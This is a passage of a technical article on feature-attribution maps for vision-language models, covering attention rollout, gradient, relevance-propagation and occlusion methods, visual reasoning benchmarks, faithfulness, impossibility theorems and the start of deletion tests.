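# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations for vision-language models on visual reasoning benchmarks

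## Attribution maps and the visual questions they are tested on

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces an answer or free text. A feature-attribution explanation gives each region of the image and each word of the question a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. The full set of numbers is an attribution map. People usually view this map as a heatmap over the image, with shading behind the words. *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes an attribution method, describes a typical use in which a radiologist reading a generated report needs to know which part of the image the answer came from.

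In an early example from *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) computed three maps for the same photograph of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap, and the same question, "What color is the firehydrant?" Each map explained the model's score for a different answer. The map for "red" was hottest on the lower, red part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" was hottest on the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. The score being explained is called the target score, and most attribution methods need one to produce a map.

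The hydrant maps covered only the image. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) also score the words of the question. Their figures shade higher-scoring words a deeper red and make lower-scoring image regions darker. The method does not guarantee strong shading on "color" and "firehydrant" and little on "the" for the hydrant question, though one might expect it.

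### From pixels to an answer

The VLMs discussed here are transformers, which work on a sequence of vectors called tokens. A text token represents a word or a piece of a word, and an image token represents a region of the image. LXMERT and VisualBERT, two models from 2019 that much of the attribution literature uses, run an object detector and make one token from each detected object. Most recent models instead cut the image into a grid of square patches. A vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a small network then maps those vectors into the space of the language model's text tokens.

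This choice limits what a map can show. A map over detected objects cannot highlight anything the detector missed, and a map over patches cannot be finer than a patch. Recent models also vary the resolution, split large images into tiles and merge neighbouring tokens. As *AnswerMap* points out, anyone who reads scores from inside such a model has to undo these steps to map them back to pixels.

Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer every token computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The attention matrix is

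$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where the rows of $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys and $d$ is their length. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and each row sums to one. The layer mixes the value vectors with these weights and adds the mixture to what each token already held, an addition known as the residual connection. Several attention heads do this side by side with different weights.

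VisualBERT joins the image tokens and the text tokens into one sequence and applies this self-attention to all of them. LXMERT keeps the two sequences separate and adds co-attention layers, in which the queries come from one modality and the keys and values from the other. In both models, an extra classification token gathers information about the whole input, and a classifier uses its final vector to score every answer in a fixed list. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a list of about a thousand answers as typical for the visual question answering systems of their time; LXMERT's has about three thousand. The target score is easy to choose because each possible answer has exactly one score.

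Today's VLMs write text. Given an image $I$ and a prompt $q$, the model produces a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ one token at a time, with probability

$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t}).$$

The target score may be the probability of one answer token, a phrase or the entire response. Each token also depends on the tokens before it, so part of the image can influence the final answer through words the model wrote earlier. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap matters to the answer. The cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution to the answer, 51st by the single strongest path through the written reasoning, and 2nd by the sum of all paths, including those through the words "wearing" and "badge".

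### Maps from inside the model

The cheapest map consists of the attention weights in the last layer, read from the row of the token that produces the answer. Unfortunately, by the last layer the vector at a patch's position holds much more than that patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer text transformer and found its attention weights almost uniform above the third layer. They took this as a sign that the positions had come to carry similar information. Their method, attention rollout, follows the mixing back to the input. With $W^{(l)}$ for the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over heads, rollout computes

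$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection. The matrix product sums over every path information could take from an input token to the answer position, and weights each path by the product of the attention weights along it.

A made-up example shows how raw attention and rollout can differ. Suppose a two-layer model has three tokens: a classification token and patches A and B. In the first layer, B gives 80% of its attention to A and 20% to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the classification token gives 20% of its attention to A and 80% to B. Raw attention from the last layer scores B four times as high as A. Rollout gives B a score of $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ and A a score of $0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.26$, because much of the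 information the classification token took from B's position had come from A.

Rollout treats attention weights as proportions of information and ignores what the rest of the network does with that information. It also has no target score. The attention weights for the hydrant photograph don't depend on which answer is being explained, so rollout would produce the same map for "red" and "yellow". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) concedes this point but defends rollout as reflecting the model's forward computation more closely than gradient methods do.

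In models that write text, each token can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would make rollout favour the first tokens in the sequence, and recommended correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to these models by appending the answer to the prompt and collecting attention from the answer's positions. The resulting maps had large artefacts on the last two image patches, which the paper tentatively attributes to tokens attending only to earlier ones.

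Gradients bring the target score in. The gradient of a score with respect to some quantity inside the model is the rate at which the score would change if that quantity changed slightly. Grad-CAM, the method behind the hydrant maps, was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers hold a stack of two-dimensional feature maps $F^k$. It computes one weight per feature map for the answer $c$ with score $y^c$ and then adds up the weighted maps:

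$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\right),$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the map and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A region scores highly if it activates features that, on average over the image, push the answer's score up. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those regions probably belong to other categories. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used. Transformers need an adaptation, and the usual one puts the attention maps of the last layer's heads in the place of the feature maps.

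Gradient-weighted attention, the method of Chefer and colleagues, combines the multiplication across layers in rollout with the gradients in Grad-CAM. Some papers call it T-MM or GAE. In each layer it first averages the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right].$$

$\nabla A$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to every attention weight, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, the plus sign keeps only positive values, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the mean over heads. A head thus counts only where it attends to something and where more of that attention would raise the target score. A relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity and grows layer by layer:

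$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}\,R.$$

For VisualBERT this one rule is enough, and the classification token's row of $R$ holds a score for every word and every image token. In the toy case, if more attention to B would lower the score for "red", taking the positive part sets that entry to zero, so B gets a score of zero however large its attention weight was. The scores therefore may not distinguish a region that counted against the answer from one that played no part, since both can end at zero.

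LXMERT needs a second matrix for the influence of image tokens on text tokens, which starts at zero because the two modalities have not yet met. Each co-attention layer updates it by

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^\top \bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii},$$

where $t$ stands for text and $i$ for image. The matrices on either side of $\bar{A}$ account for the mixing that has already happened within the text and within the image. Because the gradient weighting tends to make the accumulated values small, Chefer and colleagues first rescale them so that each token's own content and what it has absorbed from others count equally.

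Plain gradients can fail in a simple way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the input has plainly moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, their alternative, chooses a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

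$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, as it should be. In general, the scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. Each score is therefore a share of the change in output between the baseline and the input, and a different baseline gives different shares. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, even when the question is about a black cat.

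Layer-wise relevance propagation also distributes a total. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the model's output and pass it backwards, under the condition that the relevance in every layer sums to the same $f(x)$. A neuron $k$ in the upper layer hands its relevance down to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

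$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. If a neuron with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and −1, it passes down 1.5 and −0.5. Bach and colleagues stress that the condition on the sums does not settle the map, since many rules satisfy it and some give meaningless results.

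Transformers therefore need their own rules for attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions applied the rules inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them. A later version, AttnLRP, adds rules for the softmax and for the matrix products in attention. It needs one backward pass for each output token it explains, which requires substantial computing resources for long responses. Yuan and colleagues measured 87 GB of memory use at around 3,000 tokens.

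### Maps from changed inputs

The remaining families remove parts of the image and record what happens to the target score. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a grey square across the image and monitored the classifier's output, to find out whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. The occlusion score of region $i$ is

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

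where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image without that region. This measures necessity, meaning whether the answer needs the region when everything else is still there. Redundancy can hide a region from this measure. If a photograph contains two red hydrants, covering either one may leave the answer "red" untouched, and both then score close to zero.

RISE removes many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw $N$ random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, run the model on each masked image, and average the masks with the target scores as weights:

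$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is a pixel. Each mask starts as a small grid whose cells are switched on at random. The method then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Masks with independent pixels would be far too numerous to sample, and small scattered changes can swing a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to content. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which surveys methods of this type, shows that if one ignores the smoothing, $S(\lambda)$ is simply the mean prediction over the masks that leave pixel $\lambda$ visible. It follows that an irrelevant pixel gets the average score of the masked images instead of zero, so only differences within a RISE map mean anything.

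Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, average over combinations more systematically. To compute them, one adds regions to an empty image in sequence, records how much the target score changes when region $i$ is added, and averages this change over all possible orders. Cafagna, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Vision and Language Generative Models with Semantic Visual Priors*, list the properties that make these values attractive: the values add up to the outcome, interchangeable regions receive equal values, and a region that never changes the score receives zero. With $M$ regions there are $2^M$ combinations, so in practice one samples them and groups pixels into larger regions.

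Two principled attribution methods can still disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline zero and input $(1, 3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

Another approach searches for the mask directly. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) introduced a version that looks for a small region whose removal lowers the target score as much as possible. In its basic form it solves

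$$\min_{m}\; f\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \tilde{x}\big) + \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1,$$

where $m$ is 1 where the image stays and 0 where a neutral version $\tilde{x}$, for example a blurred one, takes its place. The second term penalises the removed area. The mask scores regions jointly, so it can find both red hydrants where occlusion finds neither. The search follows gradients, however, and therefore needs the model's weights. *AnswerMap* makes this observation about the heatmaps that Xing and colleagues (2025) optimised for VLM answers. The optimisation also pursues much the same quantity that a deletion test later measures, which should make one careful about a good result on that test.

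*AnswerMap* itself shows regions alone instead of removing them. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands and presents each band to the VLM with a question of the form "is the queried thing in this band?". The score of a cell is the product of the "yes" probabilities of its row and its column:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}.$$

This measures sufficiency, meaning whether a region supports the answer without its surroundings. When two objects match the query, the product also highlights the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column. More fundamentally, the probabilities come from new questions about strips of the image, so they may not reflect how the model reached its answer from the whole image.

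The families differ considerably in how much compute and model access they require. Most of the figures below come from *AnswerMap*, but the range for integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues.

| Method | What a region's score measures | Needs weights? | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | How much attention passed to the region | Yes | 1 forward pass |
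| Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention | Activation or attention, weighted by its local effect on the target score | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in output from baseline to input | Yes | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Share of the output under a redistribution rule | Yes | 1 backward pass per explained token |
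| Optimised mask | Membership in a small region that changes the target score | Yes | Many gradient steps |
| Occlusion | Necessity | No | 65 passes for an 8 × 8 grid |
| RISE | Mean target score while the region is visible | No | 4,000 to 8,000 passes |
| AnswerMap | Sufficiency | No | 16 passes for an 8 × 8 grid |

Companies do not release the weights of closed models, so only sampled Shapley values and the methods in the last three rows of the table apply to them. These methods still need a numerical score to track. *AnswerMap* ran on the closed model GPT-6-sol because its band questions need only the log-probabilities for the first answer token, which the interface returned. Mapping a long response is harder because it requires the probability of one fixed text under many altered images, which an interface does not provide if it reports probabilities only for newly generated text. For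 image captions, Cafagna and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model write a new caption for each altered image, turning each caption into a vector that represents its meaning, and using its similarity to the original caption as the target score.

### The benchmarks

A visual reasoning benchmark supplies images, questions and correct answers. For studying attribution maps, it also matters whether the benchmark records which parts of the image each question is about.

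VQA, from 2015, consists mainly of everyday photographs with free-form questions written by people, and several people answered each question. The hydrant question is of this kind. The dataset itself has no marked regions, but Das and colleagues later collected maps of where people looked to answer some of the questions.

Johnson and colleagues published CLEVR, a fully synthetic dataset, in 2017. A program renders scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders and generates questions about them, such as how many objects have the same colour as the large cube. The dataset records the position, shape, size, colour and material of every object, along with the steps that lead to each answer (find the large cube, read its colour, find the others that match, count them). From these records, one can derive exactly which objects a question involves.

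GQA (Hudson and Manning, 2019) contains questions about objects in real photographs, their attributes and their relations. A program generated the questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in each photograph with their bounding boxes, properties and relations. Each question comes with its reasoning steps and with links from words to bounding boxes. Because the scene graphs are based on human annotations, they contain mistakes and omissions that CLEVR does not have.

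V\*, by Wu and Xie (2023), tests visual search. Each of its 191 questions is about an attribute of one small object, or the spatial relation between two, in a crowded, high-resolution photograph. The benchmark provides a box around each target object. Because the target covers so little of the image, a map that misses it is easy to recognise.

The newer benchmarks are harder and have less annotation. MMStar has 1,500 questions in six areas, from coarse perception to mathematics, selected to reduce the number that a model can answer from the text alone. A model's tendency to answer this way, called its language prior, leaves image maps with little to explain. MathVista covers mathematics in charts, geometry problems, word problems and textbook figures. Researchers often use its smaller test set of 1,000 questions.

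MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, a collection of college-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in six disciplines. Its makers removed questions that text-only models could answer, added more answer options, and created a setting in which the question is part of the image. In that setting, some image tokens carry the question and others carry the evidence, so the usual division of an attribution map into image and words no longer separates the two.

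Yuan and colleagues, who use all three, note that these benchmarks provide an image, a question and a reference answer but no reasoning, and that no labels exist for which regions contributed to a response. It is unclear whether anyone could draw such labels, because the relevant region in a geometry problem might be one angle, the entire figure, or nothing if the text already states the measurements.

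### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map can be good in two senses, so even a perfect box around the right object would not fully settle how good the map is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, and that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. For an attribution map, plausibility is agreement with the regions people consider relevant, and faithfulness is agreement with what the model relied on.

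Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier labels a photograph "car" because it detected a road, a faithful map highlights the road, but a test against a box around the car marks that map as wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues met a similar case when they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 web images per class. It classified only 82% of new images correctly, and Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. A person asked to mark the relevant regions would probably have chosen a stethoscope or a uniform, and a map that highlighted those regions would have hidden the bias.

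Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. A heatmap reduces billions of operations to one number per region, and each family of methods makes that reduction differently. When a map looks wrong, the model may have relied on the wrong region, or the method may have misrepresented what the model did. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish these cases from each other or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural images, so they argued from axioms instead.

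## Why a model's answer has no single true relevance map

Checking an attribution map means comparing it with a "ground truth", but researchers use that term for at least three different regions: the one the task requires, the one people look at, and the one the model used.

### Three meanings of ground truth

Suppose a photograph shows a road junction and the question is "Is the traffic light red?" Only the lamp determines the correct answer. People answering the question will look at the lamp, but probably also at the waiting cars and the pedestrians on the crossing. The model may have answered "yes" because of the cars' brake lights, and might answer "yes" again if somebody painted over the traffic light. A map that highlights the brake lights would then be faithful to the model, but it would not match a box around the lamp and would only partly match a record of where people looked.

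An annotator, or the program that rendered a scene, can mark the region the task requires. Eye tracking with volunteers can show which region people look at. Neither method involves the model, so neither can show what the model used. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add that an expert may reject a correct explanation if the model exploits a statistical pattern that people don't know about.

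A model's answer can depend on a region of the image even when there is no object for an annotator to mark. In an experiment from *AnswerMap*, a VLM was tested on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in an image. The VLM answered "yes" 4,006 times, and the object was absent in 223 of those cases. Removing the map's highest-scoring region changed 69.5% of these false "yes" answers, while removing a random region changed 11.2%.

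*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the faithfulness of VLMs' written reasoning, describes cases of the opposite mismatch, where the attention map covers the correct region but the text gives the wrong attribute. The paper interprets this as rationalisation that overrides what the model attended to. However, the model may have misread the region, and attention to a region is weak evidence that the answer depended on it.

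The natural standard for a map's faithfulness is the region the model used. But "used" has several reasonable definitions, and they give different results even for models simple enough to understand completely.

### Two cups

An image contains two cups, one on the left ($L$) and one on the right ($R$). Let $v(S)$ be the target score when only the cups in the set $S$ are visible. The question is "Is there a cup?", and the model is perfect, so $v(S)$ is 1 if at least one cup is visible and 0 otherwise.

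Removing the left cup leaves the right one, so the left cup's necessity is $v(\{L,R\}) - v(\{R\}) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Showing the left cup alone is enough for a "yes", so its sufficiency is $v(\{L\}) - v(\varnothing) = 1 - 0 = 1$. The Shapley value averages the left cup's contribution over the two orders in which the cups can appear. If the left cup comes first, it contributes its sufficiency, and if it comes last, it contributes its necessity:

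$$\phi_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{L\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{L,R\}) - v(\{R\})\big] = 0.5.$$

The right cup gets the same three numbers. If the question is instead "Are there two cups?", the target score is 1 only if both cups are visible. Removing either cup changes the answer, so each has a necessity of 1. Neither cup alone supports a "yes", so each has a sufficiency of 0. The average is again 0.5.

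| Question | Necessity (left, right) | Sufficiency (left, right) | Shapley value (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cup? | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Are there two cups? | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

All six maps are correct. A necessity map shows what would happen if one cup were covered, and a sufficiency map shows whether one cup would have been enough. A Shapley map divides the total change in the target score between the cups. That total is 1 for both questions, and the cups are interchangeable, so each must receive half. The Shapley map alone therefore doesn't show whether covering one cup would reverse the answer, which it would for "Are there two cups?" but not for "Is there a cup?".

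Necessity and sufficiency can both miss objects that the answer depends on. Suppose an image shows three cups and the question is "Are there at least two cups?" Removing one cup leaves two, so each cup has a necessity of 0. One cup alone is too few, so each also has a sufficiency of 0. Both maps are blank, although the answer depends entirely on the cups. Each cup's Shapley value is 1/3, because when the cups are added in random order, a cup changes the score only if it is added second. Real VLMs may often behave this way. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which, for many inputs, no region the model attended to was individually necessary.

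Scores for groups of regions would resolve these cases. In the two-cup image, removing both cups changes the score by 1 for either question, and removing one changes it by 0 or 1 depending on the question, so the two results together show how the answer depends on the cups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that one score per feature cannot represent certain very simple functions of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can. However, an image of 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches and far more groups of three or more, so somebody has to decide which groups to score.

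### What "absent" means

So far a cup could simply be missing. In a real image something has to take its place, and the scores depend on what that is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, distinguish three definitions of the score for a visible set of regions $S$. With $x_S$ for the visible part of the image and $\bar S$ for the rest, they are

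$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}), \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The reference version fills the gap from one fixed image $x'$, such as a black or blurred one. The interventional version fills it with content from other images, whether or not that content fits, and averages the results. The conditional version averages over only images that match the visible part. The interventional and conditional versions give the same result when the regions vary independently, which they rarely do in photographs.

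Suppose both places hold a cup in 40% of a collection's images, neither does in another 40%, only the left does in 10% and only the right does in 10%. The question is "Is there a cup on the left?", and the model reads only the left half of the image. For an image with both cups, the Shapley values are:

| What replaces an absent region | Left cup | Right cup |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed image of an empty table | 1 | 0 |
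| Content from any other image | 0.5 | 0 |
| Content that fits the visible half | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The right cup scores 0.15 in the last row, although the model never reads that half, because cups on the left and right tend to appear together in the collection. Half of all images have a cup on the left, but among images with a cup on the right, 80% do. Seeing the right cup therefore raises the expected answer by 0.3, and the Shapley value averages this with a contribution of 0 when the left half is already visible. The score correctly shows that the right cup helps to predict the model's answer, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what the model read.

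A fixed reference image can also reduce a map to zeros. If $x'$ contains a cup on the left, the target score is 1 with or without the real cups, so both relevance scores are 0. A blurred cup that the model still recognises has much the same effect.

Omitting the baseline does not work either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that requiring the scores to add up to a total without specifying a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for every image, no region affects the output, so every region should get 0, but the scores would have to add up to 0.9.

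Two recent proposals aim to represent missing input less artificially. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) computes scores only from unmodified examples in a dataset. This avoids strange inputs but makes each map depend on the chosen dataset. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead trained a text model, Steerling-8B, on sequences in which a special mask token hides some of the words. The model therefore learned that the mask means "no information here", and replacing a word with it produces the kind of input the model saw in training. A VLM whose training never included missing patches has no equivalent way to represent a removed patch.

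### The impossibility theorems

The cups show that two models with opposite behaviour can share a Shapley map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. They consider a user who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves within a small distance $\delta$ of its current value, such as whether the output rises or falls as a pixel gets brighter. The user has to answer from the attribution map alone.

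Call the user's lowest probability of recognising a rising model, over all rising models, the specificity, and the corresponding figure for falling models the sensitivity. A user who ignores the map and says "falling" with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. The theorem states that no way of reading the map can beat this trade-off:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

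It applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, it gives each feature the score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the most widely used way to estimate Shapley values, meet both conditions.

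The theorem also needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the small range in question, as a black image does for a bright pixel. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise-linear continuation elsewhere, which is usually true of moderately sized neural networks.

The main step of the proof considers a model that depends on only one feature. Completeness and linearity then force that feature's score to equal $f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(X)$. The model's behaviour near the input fixes $f(x)$, but the average depends partly on its behaviour far away. Changing the function far from the input can therefore give the score any desired value.

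For example, take a pixel with brightness 0.8 and a black baseline. Between brightness 0.7 and 0.9, model P outputs $t$ for brightness $t$, and model Q outputs $1.6 - t$, so both output 0.8 for this pixel. If both output 0.3 for a black pixel, both give the pixel a score of 0.5, although brightening it raises P's output and lowers Q's. If both output 0.8 for a black pixel, both scores drop to 0, although the models still respond to small changes in brightness as before. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the feature is irrelevant.

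This is a worst-case result, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the structure of real data and training might help, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, moved single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the maps predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

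The image results may not hold for VLMs, because the image models were small convolutional classifiers and each feature was a single pixel, whereas a VLM map usually scores patches. Plain gradients also failed on images, although the theorem does not cover them because they are linear but not complete. This suggests that the theorem explains only part of the problem with images.

The theorem doesn't apply to many of the maps people compute for VLMs. Gradient-weighted attention discards negative contributions and does not aim at a fixed total. Occlusion isn't complete, because it gives both cups a score of 0 for "Is there a cup?" when the total change is 1. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) proves that the scores from its method for language models are neither complete nor linear. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change its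 results, and their sum is arbitrary. The theorem doesn't show that such methods fail, but it also gives no reason to think they succeed.

Bilodeau and colleagues also describe what remains possible. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient reliably separates features the output is sensitive to from features it is not. For larger changes, one can query the model repeatedly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and one wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ within distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and finds a real effect with a probability of at least

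$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries are enough for about 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels, according to the paper.

In the main follow-up, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's prediction alone would allow. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because one can alter such a function in a tiny neighbourhood of the input without changing its predictions elsewhere. They become informative if one knows limits on the gradient's size and how quickly it changes. SHAP is likewise uninformative for decision trees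 of unlimited depth but informative for trees of bounded depth. Explaining any finite number of inputs does not remove the problem.

This is compatible with the positive result for gradients, because a gradient may describe only a vanishingly small neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data. If their reasoning extends to VLMs, a map would need to come with a bound on how abruptly the target score can change between similar images.

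*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a separate theorem, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them differently, and then no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters most to someone who wants one explanation to hold after the model is retrained, and less to someone explaining a single fixed model.

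### Fixing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that one should define the task before choosing a method, and much of the later literature agrees. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two maps is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that the problem should be stated formally before anyone designs a method. They hold that no single explanation can serve all three users in their example: a developer who wants to know which features a model uses, a physician who wants to know whether it relies on confounded features, and a regulator who wants to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects its decisions.

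For the cups, a sufficiently precise question would be: how much does the probability of "yes" fall if a stretch of empty table replaces the left cup and everything else stays the same? This has one correct answer, and a map can be right or wrong about it. Madsen and colleagues build this idea into their definition of faithfulness. They name a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and require the change that the map predicts, $\hat\Delta$, to stay close to the observed change $\Delta$:

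$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi.$$

They also require that the model was trained to handle the altered inputs. A map can then be faithful for one set of interventions but not for another, as the Shapley map of the cups is.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead define scores for functions so simple that the right attribution seems obvious, then build up the scores for complex models from these. However, different choices for the simple functions lead to different existing methods, so this approach still requires a choice at that simpler level.

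When a question this precise concerns a single region, I think the map is unnecessary, because one can replace the cup and look at the result. A map is more useful when there are too many interventions to run, as with the 19,110 pairs of patches. Its scores then serve as predictions that one can test on a random sample of pairs.

Even then, some questions cannot be answered from the model alone, because their answers also depend on the world. Haufe and colleagues give an algebraic example that can be adapted to a photograph. Suppose a model classifies whether a lamp is on. The brightness around the lamp is the sum of lamplight and daylight, and a distant wall shows only the daylight, so the model subtracts the wall's brightness. If the wall is blacked out, the model may classify an unlit lamp as on, so a deletion test would count the wall as important. But the wall alone carries no information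 about the lamp, and when the real daylight changes, both regions change together and the output stays the same.

Haufe and colleagues think such cases cast doubt on the notion of a model "using" a feature. An engineer who sees the wall highlighted might conclude that the model had learned a spurious shortcut, and remove the only feature that makes it accurate in daylight. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that detecting such shortcuts requires knowledge of how the data came about, which current attribution methods cannot provide.

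## Deletion and insertion tests

Replacing a cup in an image with empty table shows how that region affects the model's output. Deletion and insertion tests make many such replacements, in the order given by an attribution map, and summarize the results in one number. They don't need marked regions, so researchers can run them on benchmarks that lack them, such as MMStar and MathVista. Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests in the RISE paper, and some later papers call the scores "RISE" scores even when the maps come from other methods.

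### The procedure

We can divide the earlier photograph of the road junction into four regions: lamp, cars, road and sky. Suppose that, when asked "Is the traffic light red?", the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the full image, 0.7 without the cars, 0.5 without the lamp and 0.1 without either. Removing the road or the sky never changes the probability. Map A ranks the regions lamp, cars, road, sky, and map B ranks them cars, road, lamp, sky.

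A deletion test starts from the full image. It replaces the highest-scoring region with a fill, such as grey or blur, runs the model again, records the target score, and continues down the ranking until every region is filled. An insertion test starts from the completely filled image and restores the regions in the same order. The choice of fill can change the result.

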